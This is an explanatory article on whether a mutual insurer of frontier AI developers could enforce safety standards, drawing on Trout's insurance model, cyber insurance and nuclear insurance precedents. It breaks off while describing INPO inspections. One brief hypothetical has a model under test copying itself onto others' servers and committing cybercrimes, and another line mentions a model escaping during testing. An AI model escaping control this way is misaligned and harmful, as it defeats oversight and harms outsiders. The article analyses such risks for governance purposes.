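# Mutual insurance as a way to enforce AI safety standards, and why existential risk cannot be insured

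## Liability, insurance and mutuals: the background

A mutual insurer, or mutual, is an insurance company whose policyholders own it. Members pay into a common fund that covers their losses, and they share any surplus or shortfall. Homeowners, shipowners, law firms and nuclear plant operators have formed mutuals. Several writers now propose one for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, most recently Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. Safety standards and audits would become conditions of coverage, which a company must meet to get, keep or collect on its policy. Each company would also have money at stake in how its rivals behave. The mutual was still a proposal when Dattani's article appeared in September 2026.

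### How liability insurance works

A firm that harms other people may owe them damages. Under liability insurance, the firm pays an insurer a regular fee, called the premium, and the insurer promises to pay such damages within the terms of the policy.

Wolf River Electric, an American solar-panel installer, sued Google for $110 million, claiming that false AI-generated search results had cost it $24 million in sales (Riedenstein, 2025, *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*). Suppose the defendant in such a case had to pay the full amount and held a policy with a retention (the first part of a loss, which the insured pays itself) of $5 million and a limit (the most the insurer will pay) of $50 million on top of that. The defendant would pay the first $5 million, the insurer the next $50 million, and the defendant the remaining $55 million.

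The $50 million figure is realistic. Munich Re sells cover for errors by AI models up to that amount, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That is small compared with the liabilities that the largest AI companies may face. Munich Re mainly sells reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own large losses. The insurer in the example might keep $10 million of its $50 million exposure and pay a reinsurer to take the other $40 million.

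Insurance works when "the premiums of the many meet the claims of the few", as Artzt and deVadoss put it in *Agentic AI and the law*. If a thousand firms each have a one-in-a-hundred chance every year of a $10 million loss, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million. It can cover them by charging each firm $100,000 a year, plus something for expenses and profit. This works only if the losses are largely independent. Correlated losses tend to strike many policyholders at the same time. If all thousand firms run the same software and one flaw causes each of them a $10 million loss in the same week, the claims come to $10 billion, but the fund holds only $100 million.

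Insurance also changes how people behave. Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears part of the loss. For example, the owner of a fully insured warehouse may put off repairing the sprinklers. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), the size of this effect depends mainly on the policy limit, because the insured has less to lose when the insurer covers more. Insurers counter moral hazard with retentions, inspections, risk-based premiums, and refusal to pay policyholders who break the terms. Adverse selection occurs when insurers cannot tell high risks from low ones, and the people most at risk tend to buy the most insurance. If an insurer charges every homeowner in a town the same fire premium, the owners of wooden houses sign up and the owners of brick ones leave.

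A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it may cause, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. This problem exists before anyone buys insurance. Suppose a start-up with $1 billion in assets sells a product that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. A precaution that removes the danger would cost $20 million a year and prevent an expected $50 million of harm a year, so the start-up ought to take it. But the start-up can lose at most $1 billion, so the precaution is worth only $1 million a year to its owners. A firm that considers only its own money will skip it.

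### Who owns the insurer

Everything so far applies regardless of who owns the insurer. But ownership determines who bears the losses in a bad year and who writes the rules, and it varies more among insurers than people usually assume.

| Form | Who owns it | Who pays when losses exceed premiums | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder-owned insurer | Outside investors | The shareholders, through the insurer's capital, and its reinsurers | Managers who answer to the shareholders |
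| Mutual | Its policyholders | The members, through reserves and sometimes calls, and its reinsurers | A board that the members elect |
| Pure captive | The one company it insures | That company, and any reinsurers | That company |
| Group captive | The several companies it insures | Those companies, through the capital they put in, and any reinsurers | Those companies jointly |
| Self-insurance | There is no insurer | The firm, from its own funds | The firm |

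A call, or retrospective premium, is an extra payment that a mutual charges its members after a loss. If a mutual has five equal members and claims exceed its fund by $500 million, each member owes another $100 million. Calls are the most direct way one member's accident costs the others money. A group captive can work in much the same way, and differs from a mutual mainly in legal form.

A pure captive is a subsidiary that insures its own parent. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that Google and Microsoft already have them. The money and the authority to object to what the parent does both stay within one corporate group, whereas in a mutual no single policyholder controls the board. Trout expects pure captives to do almost nothing for safety, because they lack independence and cannot coordinate an industry.

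A company can also self-insure without a subsidiary. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, and Anthropic is reportedly paying part of a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds, according to Econofact.

Competitors sometimes insure one another. According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), many of the largest American law firms have formed mutuals, although they compete for the same clients and could buy professional liability cover on the open market.

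### The Philadelphia Contributionship

Writers on AI insurance often begin with a mutual from colonial Philadelphia. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives the popular account, in which Benjamin Franklin founded the Philadelphia Contributionship in 1752 and it encouraged brick construction, spread fire-prevention practices and improved firefighters' equipment in a city of tightly packed wooden houses. The records support much of this account, but events moved more slowly than it suggests.

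Franklin was one of seventy-five leading citizens who subscribed to the rules in early 1752 and borrowed the design from a London fire insurer, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship*. Members paid a deposit for a seven-year policy and got it back if no fire occurred. The founders had a warning from Charleston, South Carolina, where correlated losses from a single great fire in 1740 overwhelmed a mutual that had opened five years earlier.

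From the start, the Contributionship surveyed every house before insuring it. The directors chose two master builders from among themselves to inspect each property, and the whole board then set the rate. The Philadelphia Contributionship's *Surveying the Present*, an essay in the company's digital archive, lists what the surveyors recorded: dimensions, construction, the thickness of the party walls, and whether the roof had a trap door and railings, which helped people fight roof fires. Owners of brick houses with nine-inch party walls and a railed roof with a door onto it paid the lowest rates, while owners of wooden houses with plastered wooden partitions paid the highest.

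At first the company set premiums for wooden buildings rather than refusing them. It banned them only in 1769, according to The Philadelphia Contributionship's *Timeline*. In 1768 its clerk was told not to send a surveyor to any house outside the city until the owner had put up iron rails and made a trap door, which is a condition of coverage in the strict sense. A neighbouring building could also count as a hazard. One history of the company, *The Philadelphia Contributionship*, records that it turned down a Mrs Lydia Biddle because of an unlawful wooden bakehouse adjoining her home.

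It is harder to tell how much the company contributed to Philadelphia's use of brick. According to the Encyclopedia, its refusal to insure wooden properties encouraged brick building. But if the bakehouse was unlawful, the law was already encouraging brick too. In 1795 the company also joined other insurers in petitioning the city to ban wooden buildings in crowded districts, which suggests that refusing cover had not been enough.

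In 1784 the Contributionship's policyholders voted against insuring houses with trees in front (the Encyclopedia dates the refusal to 1781), because trees could feed a fire and got in the way of the equipment. Members who wanted to keep their trees left and founded a rival, the Mutual Assurance Company, known as the Green Tree. The Contributionship dropped its ban in 1810 and its extra deposit for trees in 1823. A mutual's safety rules have little influence on members who can get cover elsewhere without them, which limits how well a mutual can govern an industry.

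### The frontier developers and three kinds of harm

The members of an AI mutual would be the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Trout names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI belong with them, since on 29 September 2026 executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits for frontier models, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

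The harms these companies might cause fall into three kinds, and the case for a mutual looks different for each.

Ordinary product harm is the kind courts and insurers already deal with. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists misleading outputs, deepfakes, privacy violations, intellectual property disputes, fraud, product defects and discriminatory decisions. Wolf River's lost sales are also in this category, as are the harms alleged in lawsuits that seven families brought against frontier developers in November 2025. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes these lawsuits, which accuse chatbots of inducing psychosis and encouraging suicide. Such harm can be terrible for victims and expensive for the company, but it does not by itself threaten to ruin a large developer.

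A catastrophic loss is large enough to ruin a developer or its insurer, but courts, payers and claimants still exist afterward. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on AI insurance, discusses catastrophic losses from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and loss of control over an AI system. For scale, Trout cites the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States alone an estimated $16 trillion.

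An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. It leaves nobody to pay or be paid.

Whether a loss is catastrophic or existential depends on what remains afterwards, not on the amount of money lost. A loss is catastrophic if there is still someone with a claim, a court that can order payment, and a payer whose money still buys something. The pandemic left all of these in place, so its loss of $16 trillion counts as catastrophic. The same type of accident can fall into either category. A laboratory mistake that released an engineered virus would be catastrophic if the virus killed ten million people and existential if it killed everybody. A collapse that lasted two generations and then ended would not be permanent, but for insurance purposes it belongs with the existential cases because no one could file or pay a claim while it lasted.

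The distinction is easy to lose because writers use "uninsurable" for both kinds of risk. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. That is a shortage of capital and expertise, which could be eased by more capital or by a government backstop, a state promise to pay losses above what private insurance covers. Extinction is uninsurable in a stricter sense, because no one would be left to receive a payout. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, counts existential risks as uninsurable and describes an "extreme judgment-proof problem", because hardly anyone could be held to account afterwards. He proposes a compulsory state scheme whose fees rise with the risk. Any effect the scheme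 had on extinction risk would have to come from these fees, which developers would pay before any disaster.

### The case for an AI mutual in four premises

The argument for a mutual of frontier developers depends on four assumptions. Trout makes the argument in the most detail. He has a commercial interest in it, because he works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up that Dattani co-founded. He states that he finished the research before joining and that the company did not pay for it.

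1. Insurance can make firms safer. This is the claim of regulation by insurance: insurers, in protecting their own money, make the insured safer than liability alone would, moral hazard included. Go back to the start-up that skipped a $20 million precaution. An insurer answerable for the whole $50 billion could charge at least $50 million a year less if the start-up took the precaution, and the start-up would then take it. For this the insurer must be able to see the precaution and must carry most of the loss; with a limit of $1 billion the discount shrinks to $1 million and the precaution again goes undone. The start-up must also hold the policy in the first place, and it has little reason to pay $50 million a year to protect $1 billion of its own assets against a one-in-a-thousand risk. Trout accepts that the market will not produce the result by itself, and one option he puts forward is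 a legal duty to insure against catastrophic risks.

2. A mutual can do this where ordinary insurers cannot. Commercial insurers have little appetite for catastrophic AI risk, and outsiders may struggle to judge a technology that changes so fast. Developers understand it better than anyone, and in a mutual they would have a financial reason to watch one another. They are also fierce competitors, and it is an open question whether they would show one another enough to make the watching worthwhile.

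3. The risks that matter can be insured, or fall along with those that can. The first half concerns catastrophic losses, where the doubts are about price, capital and correlation among a handful of members. The second half is there because of existential catastrophe, which no policy can cover. A mutual could lower that risk only indirectly, if the safeguards it demanded against large survivable accidents also made the unsurvivable ones less likely.

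4. The law permits the arrangement. Antitrust law, which most other countries call competition law, restricts agreements and conduct that limit competition, and a mutual would have rivals agree on common standards and sometimes deny cover to a company that fell short of them. Trout points out that an American statute, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law. The shield does not extend to boycotts, and he concludes that the mutual could not shut out a developer arbitrarily.

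## When insurance makes an industry safer and when it does not

The case for a mutual starts from the premise that insurance can make AI developers safer despite moral hazard. Because cover weakens a firm's incentive to take care, an insurer would have to offset that effect and then make the firm safer than it would be without insurance. In a December 2025 article, Trout works out when an insurer can do this.

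### Trout's model

The model starts from an ideal world in which nobody has insurance, everyone is rational and well informed, and courts make firms pay for all the harm they are legally responsible for. Firms in that world take the efficient level of care, which means they spend on safety until one more dollar of precaution would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Trout then adds factors that this ideal world leaves out.

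1. Distortions in markets or in people's judgment usually leave care too low before anyone buys insurance.
2. Insurance brings moral hazard, which lowers care further.
3. The insurer works to reduce its losses, which raises care again.

Insurance makes a firm safer when the insurer's efforts raise care by more than moral hazard lowers it. Trout calls this a net regulatory effect. In a made-up example, the efficient level of care is 100 and distortions hold a firm at 60. If moral hazard takes away 15 points and the insurer's efforts add 35, the firm ends at 80 and the public is safer. If the efforts add only 5, the firm ends at 50 and the public would have been safer without insurance. A firm already at 100 has no room to improve, so insurance can only leave it there or make it worse. This is why Trout devotes much of the article to looking for distortions.

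Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, sort the ways insurers can reduce losses into seven groups: risk-based pricing, underwriting (choosing whom to insure), contract design, claims management, loss prevention services, research and education, and dealings with public regulators. Car insurers, for example, developed crashworthiness tests long before the federal road safety agency did and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

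Insurance can make an industry safer only if the insured can be held liable, because an insurer has nothing to lose from harm that nobody can sue over. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on a state report about frontier AI, objects that the state report treated insurance alone as enough to make companies bear their own costs.

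### What insurance does for a firm that cannot pay

Judgment-proofness is the distortion economists have studied most. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and each year there is a 2% chance that one of its systems causes $500 billion of harm. A precaution costing $1 billion a year would cut that chance to 1%. This would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year, so the precaution is worthwhile for society. But the developer can lose only its own $50 billion, so the precaution saves it just $0.5 billion a year. Because that is less than the precaution costs, the developer declines to take it.

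Now suppose the law requires the developer to carry $200 billion of cover, at a premium that depends on its conduct. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit, the premium is $4 billion a year without the precaution (2% of $200 billion) and $2 billion with it. Spending $1 billion on the precaution saves the developer $2 billion in premiums, so it takes the precaution. Doing so also protects the developer's own assets, which are still at risk because the harm is much larger than the cover.

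The scheme fails if the insurer cannot observe whether the developer takes the precaution. The premium is then the same either way, so the precaution again saves the developer only $0.5 billion, and the developer does not take it. The insurer expects this and charges $4 billion a year, but the risk does not fall.

| Situation | Yearly saving from the $1 billion precaution | Decision |
|---|---|---|
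| No insurance | $0.5 billion | Declines |
| $200 billion of cover, insurer sees the precaution | $2.5 billion | Accepts |
| $200 billion of cover, insurer does not see it | $0.5 billion | Declines |
| $20 billion of cover, insurer sees it | $0.7 billion | Declines |

The insurer does not have to observe the developer's conduct perfectly. Any discount above $0.5 billion, a quarter of the full discount, is enough to persuade the developer to take the precaution. But an insurer that cannot observe conduct at all can make the developer less careful. Suppose the developer had $200 billion in assets and the possible harm was $150 billion. Uninsured, it would take the precaution because doing so would save it $1.5 billion. With $200 billion of cover at a premium that does not depend on its conduct, it would save nothing and drop the precaution.

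The last row of the table matters because Trout puts the most cover that any one company can buy commercially at about $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a bill of that size themselves, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic fall in between, because each might raise the money from investors or might lose its investors. (His figures for the start-ups date from the first half of 2025.) He concludes that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem, which he says surprised him, since he had argued the opposite in earlier work. He also doubts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much differently if the law made OpenAI and xAI keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of an accident.

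That conclusion depends on how large the damages are. Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it, but a catastrophe could cost far more. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people, where the damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible policy. Commercial cover therefore does little to stop the largest developers from being judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages they owe. They can already pay for a $20 billion harm themselves, and the cover is too small to make much difference to a $500 billion one.

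### Other reasons developers may take too little care

If Trout is right, the case for insurance rests mostly on five other distortions.

He discusses the race for market share at greatest length. In early 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times, which makes sense only if they expect an enormous market. The race increases research spending, but directs it towards work that wins customers. Developers work hard to stop chatbots from confidently stating falsehoods because success would bring a large competitive advantage, but preventing a rare disaster brings no comparable reward. As evidence of neglect, he cites press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of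 machine learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority, though their opinions cannot show how much research would be efficient.

Start-ups that lose money every year have a further reason to hurry. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric modelled firms that can go bankrupt from either poor profits or an accident. When poor profits are the greater danger, firms take even less care than being judgment-proof alone would predict. Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance helps here, and would rather make firms hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout objects that such a rule could push more firms towards bankruptcy. He adds that insurance spreads the cost of accidents over time rather than just delaying it, and that insurers can do more than charge premiums. He accepts that fair premiums alone would leave the racing firms with the same trade-offs. But an insurer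 that covers several rivals has no stake in which one wins, so it can hold them all to the same minimum safeguards.

One developer pays up front for safety research, and its rivals can copy much of what it learns. When safety improves, an insurer that covers the whole industry gains on every policy it has sold. American car insurers solved a similar problem by jointly funding an institute that rates vehicles and studies safer designs. Trout warns that insurers would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to the products they already insure, and some researchers think safety will require them.

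Developers also share a reputation. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 hurt the entire American nuclear industry, and a comparable AI accident could do the same to every developer. Each developer benefits from the others' caution and is tempted to spend less on its own. Even well-intentioned developers face what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If five developers decide independently whether a powerful system is safe to release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 23%.

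Some developers may expect a government bailout, since American administrations of both parties increasingly treat frontier AI as vital to the economy and national security. If they take less care as a result, economists call this charity hazard. Help could also take the form of emergency services, relief for victims or generous contracts. Trout is cautious about this argument, because his brief look at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 suggested that such help was quite limited. He also notes that the government is less likely to rescue a developer after an accident that provokes a regulatory backlash, so fears about reputation and hopes of a bailout partly offset each other.

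Finally, founders may be overconfident. People tend either to exaggerate very small probabilities or to treat them as zero, and young companies that have never had a disaster manage such risks worse than old ones. Venture capital rewards founders who take big gambles, and the developer most willing to race ahead probably also underestimates the danger most. Insurers have more practice with rare losses, and regulators force them to prepare. European rules, for example, require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in two hundred. But insurers have short-sighted employees too, and an underwriter may price a policy too low to win business today and leave the losses to a successor.

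Trout does not try to measure these distortions or the corrections insurers might provide. He gives good reasons to think that frontier developers take too little care against catastrophe, but he does not show that insurers' efforts would outweigh the moral hazard, because nobody has estimated the size of either effect. Several of the distortions also explain why developers would not buy enough cover on their own, so he recommends compulsory insurance.

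### Why the effect should be larger for catastrophes that hit outsiders

Trout separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. An example of the first is a developer's coding agent putting a fault into a customer's software and shutting down the customer's business. An example of the second is a model under test copying itself onto other people's servers and committing a series of cybercrimes against people who never dealt with the developer.

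Customers can switch to a competitor if a product is dangerous, so a developer has reasons to protect them even where liability is weak, which leaves less for an insurer to correct. Outsiders can't take their business elsewhere, so apart from regulation and conscience, only the threat of damages protects them. Anything that weakens this threat, such as bankruptcy or overconfidence, therefore does more harm when outsiders are at risk.

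The size of the possible losses also matters. A company learns about its own mistakes from frequent small accidents, which cost it money every month, but it learns nothing from a rare catastrophe until it happens. Insurers can sell cover for small risks cheaply, wait for claims and adjust the price. When a single claim could ruin them, they have to study the danger beforehand. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

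The best empirical support comes from studies of pollution insurance. According to the studies Trout collects, insurance against rare and severe pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from waste storage tanks, appears to reduce harm. Insurance against frequent minor pollution appears to help only slightly, and sometimes to make matters worse. Trout's model predicts this pattern. However, a storage tank is much easier to inspect than a frontier model, so the studies provide little evidence about whether an insurer could observe the precautions that matter in AI.

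Insurance is also poorly suited to preventing some of the disasters people fear. Trout writes that insurers can only hope to reduce accidents, and that losses involving crime or deliberate misuse are harder for them to handle. Yet several of the catastrophes he lists, including attacks with biological or chemical weapons, would probably involve a crime. A developer's insurer could demand better safeguards against misuse, but the size of the loss would depend partly on attackers it does not insure and cannot inspect.

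### The dispute among insurance scholars

Lawyers argued over regulation by insurance well before anyone applied it to AI. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the case for it in a 2012 article. A condensed version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, notes that regulators need information to find out what firms do, set a standard and decide what happens to those who miss it. Government regulators generally have no advantage in this, and their pay doesn't depend on performance. To stay in business, insurers have to learn how likely and how costly accidents are, and they lose their own money if they get it wrong. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, places the article in a larger debate over whether private law or public agencies control safety risks better.

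Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022. They accept that insurers fight moral hazard but deny that insurers commonly go further and can stand in for safety regulation. One of their arguments, as Trout reports it, is that competition leads insurers to do too little to teach clients how to prevent accidents. If an insurer spends $10 million on this teaching, a competitor that spent nothing can then offer those safer clients a lower premium, so each insurer has reason to let the others pay for it.

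The evidence is mixed. American drivers who let insurers monitor them for a possible discount became 30% safer. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Trout counts this as a success for insurance, though better machinery was also partly responsible. But researchers have found that insurers of company directors often do little to prevent corporate wrongdoing. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims tend to coach them more in avoiding lawsuits than in treating their staff better.

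In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat argue that insurers may profit if the world becomes more dangerous. When cyber insurers pay ransoms, the money finances further attacks, which raise demand for cyber insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz are sceptical too, but they do not go this far. They also agree with Trout that specialised insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses, so the two sides disagree less about a dedicated AI insurer than about insurance in general.

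Trout has an interest in this argument because he works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if the world relied on insurers to govern AI. He had already argued for AI insurance in a public essay with Dattani and the company's chief executive, Rune Kvist, which disclosed all three authors' ties to the company. He says that the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research for his article, and that his employer did not finance it. He thanks both Logue and Schwarcz for comments on the article. One of his findings goes against his employer's interest, since he sees little reason to require companies to insure against ordinary product harm, which is the market that AI insurance start-ups serve.

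### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers companies against losses from hacking, data breaches and similar events. It is the closest precedent for AI insurance because it also deals with software that changes quickly. Drawing on this precedent in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect liability insurers to price AI cover in ways that give firms little reason to reduce the risk.

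Their evidence concerns what cyber insurers have done in practice:

- Insurers struggle to judge how well a particular company protects itself. Premiums depend heavily on facts that are easy to check, such as the company's size and sector.
- Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers had to raise premiums quickly to catch up.
- Insurers protect themselves against the largest losses with exclusions and low limits. A risk that an insurer has excluded is one it has no reason to reduce.
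- After a breach, insurers sometimes provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, because written findings could serve as evidence of negligence. The company is safer in court but learns less about how to prevent the next breach.

Trout answered them in January 2026, arguing that cyber insurers have begun to solve the information problem. They used to rely on long annual questionnaires, but now they scan their customers' systems continuously, with help from the large cloud providers. They have also agreed on some controls that every customer must have, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Riedenstein likewise credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard in the 2010s. This is a success, but the control already existed and insurers can easily check for it.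 Nobody has yet found a control that does as much for the safety of a frontier model.

According to Trout, AI also has an advantage over nuclear power here, because an insurer can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails. This works for a product on sale, but it does not help with a model that escapes during internal testing unless the developer gives the insurer access before release.

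Trout replies to the point about crude pricing with figures on cyber insurers' profits. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums in claims, a share called the loss ratio. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, less than a third of its worldwide cost, yet the loss ratio for cyber insurance that year was only 32.4%. The $3 billion includes losses under other kinds of policy, so the low ratio is weaker evidence of good pricing than it looks. Trout attributes the bad years of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, and loss ratios have since returned to their earlier levels. Cyber insurers can evidently protect their own money, but a low loss ratio doesn't show whether they made their customers safer. Trout also says that the profits partly reflect exclusions, and that the figures are little evidence of how accurately insurers price any one customer.

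Trout argues that crude pricing could still help by slowing expansion. Even if premiums ignore how careful a developer is, they rise with how much it does, so a company that deploys its models twice as widely would pay more. But the developer in the worked example would still decline its precaution, which weakens the premise considerably. The effect on expansion may also be small. Trout expects premiums for catastrophic cover to be high but affordable for the major developers, and a company that believes it is racing for a market worth trillions is unlikely to slow down because of them.

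For now, insurers are mostly leaving the market. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies, according to a news report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal", because many businesses will not do what they cannot insure. These exclusions may discourage businesses from using AI, but they give developers no particular reason to build safer models.

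Trout largely concedes the point about lawyers. An insurer reduces its losses equally well by preventing harm or by preventing a successful lawsuit, and it will choose whichever is cheaper. He thinks only a change in the law can fix this. Breach disclosure laws have already made it harder for companies and their insurers to hide bad news. California took a similar step for AI in September 2025 with a law that requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. But as Schwarcz and Wolff point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), the law does not focus on making developers liable for the harm their systems cause. A year earlier, the governor had vetoed a bill that did.

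The form of liability matters even more if one insurer covers the whole industry, as a mutual might. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was less careful than it should have been, and courts tend to judge that by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer of every developer could then keep claims down by making sure that they all meet the usual standard and that it never rises. Trout acknowledges that such an insurer might even oppose improvements, because one developer's better safeguards would make the others look negligent. He therefore prefers a no-fault rule for catastrophes, under which the developer pays however careful it was, so the insurer could not save money by holding the standard down.

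## Mutuals that enforce safety rules in nuclear power and shipping

American nuclear plant owners and the world's shipowners own mutuals that set conditions on how members run their plants and ships. These are the two main precedents for an AI mutual. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) draws on the nuclear system for his AI proposals and considers it a success. But a mutual is only one part of that system, and it does not cover harm to the public.

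### Who does what in American nuclear power

Four names come up in discussions of nuclear insurance, and people often confuse them.

| Name | What it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | A federal law of 1957 | Caps what the industry owes the public after an accident and makes every reactor owner contribute |
| American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) | A pool of commercial insurers | Insures plant owners against claims from outsiders |
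| Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) | A mutual of plant owners | Insures the members' own plants |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | A nonprofit that the industry pays for | Inspects and grades plants, and sells no insurance |

If a reactor accident contaminates a nearby town, the townspeople's claims go to ANI, and then to all the reactor owners under the Price-Anderson Act. NEIL pays to clean up the plant. Other countries also use national pools of insurers and industry mutuals, such as EMANI and ELINI in Europe, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*.

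### Paying the victims of a reactor accident

Congress had two aims when it passed the Price-Anderson Act, according to a 2021 report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. It wanted victims to have money to claim, and it wanted private companies to enter an industry where the prospect of enormous claims put them off. The Act now runs until the end of 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) sets out who pays:

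1. The owner of each site buys $500 million of liability cover from ANI. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million a site.
2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, every owner pays a call of up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. Ninety-five reactors take part, so the calls can raise about $15 billion.
3. If a court finds that this may not be enough, owners pay up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million a reactor. That brings the total to a little over $16 billion.
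4. Congress then decides whether to provide further relief.

The calls fall equally on every reactor of 100 megawatts or more (Congressional Research Service, 2025). If an accident caused $3.5 billion of damage to the public, ANI would pay the first $500 million, and the remaining $3 billion would come to about $32 million for each of the 95 reactors. A company that owned only the damaged reactor would pay about $32 million, less than 1% of the harm it caused. A careful company with ten reactors on the other side of the country would pay about $316 million.

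Sharing damages this way weakens each owner's financial reason to protect the public from its own reactor, because others pay almost all of the damages. It also gives each owner a reason to worry about everyone else's reactors. This worry makes the industry safer only if owners can use it to put pressure on one another, and the calls do not help them do so because running a safer plant does not earn an owner a lower call.

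ANI also puts some pressure on plant owners. According to Trout, its specialist engineers regularly inspect plants, and owners receive their reports and recommendations. ANI has no competitor in liability cover, so it avoids the problem that worried Abraham and Schwarcz about ordinary insurers, whose rivals can profit from their safety advice.

Only the commercial insurance paid for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which part of a reactor core melted. Insurers had $140 million available. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families later returned what they had not spent. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The damages never came close to the level at which other reactor owners would have had to contribute.

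Trout would borrow three features of this system for AI catastrophes. A developer would be liable whether or not it was at fault, nobody else would be liable, and the law would cap the amount. A cap normally weakens the incentive to take care, but Trout argues that developers already can't pay damages beyond their own resources. A cap well above those resources, combined with compulsory insurance, would leave them with more at stake than before. Copying the nuclear total of $16 billion would instead reduce the largest AI developers' liability, because they could pay more than that themselves. Trout has much larger sums in mind, but doubts that raising a cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

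### The mutual and the inspectors

NEIL, a mutual, insures its members against damage to their plants, the cost of decontamination and losses when power production is interrupted. After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that plant owners might be unable to pay to clean up their own sites, so it required them to buy insurance for the cleanup. American owners must now have at least $1.06 billion of on-site cover at each reactor site, and they can buy it only from NEIL.

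NEIL aims to have enough money to pay for two losses at the full limit of its policies, according to a June 2026 assessment by AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' finances. If it needs more, it can call on each member to pay ten times the member's annual premium. It has never done so. To help ensure they would pay, members must keep an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral. The South Texas Project paid an annual premium of $1.963 million under Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2006), so a call on that policy would come to nearly $20 million.

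NEIL also buys reinsurance from a pool that American Nuclear Insurers runs, so commercial insurers share some of the risk to the plants. NEIL employs nuclear engineers to help members prevent losses. It can also use INPO's judgment of how well each member runs its plants.

The US nuclear power industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, two months after a presidential commission on Three Mile Island told it to set and police its own standards. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described its methods in a 2011 report.

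At that time a team of about twenty people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing up and reviewing its findings. The inspectors watched operators deal with simulated emergencies. They avoided checklists because INPO thought these would encourage people to tick boxes.

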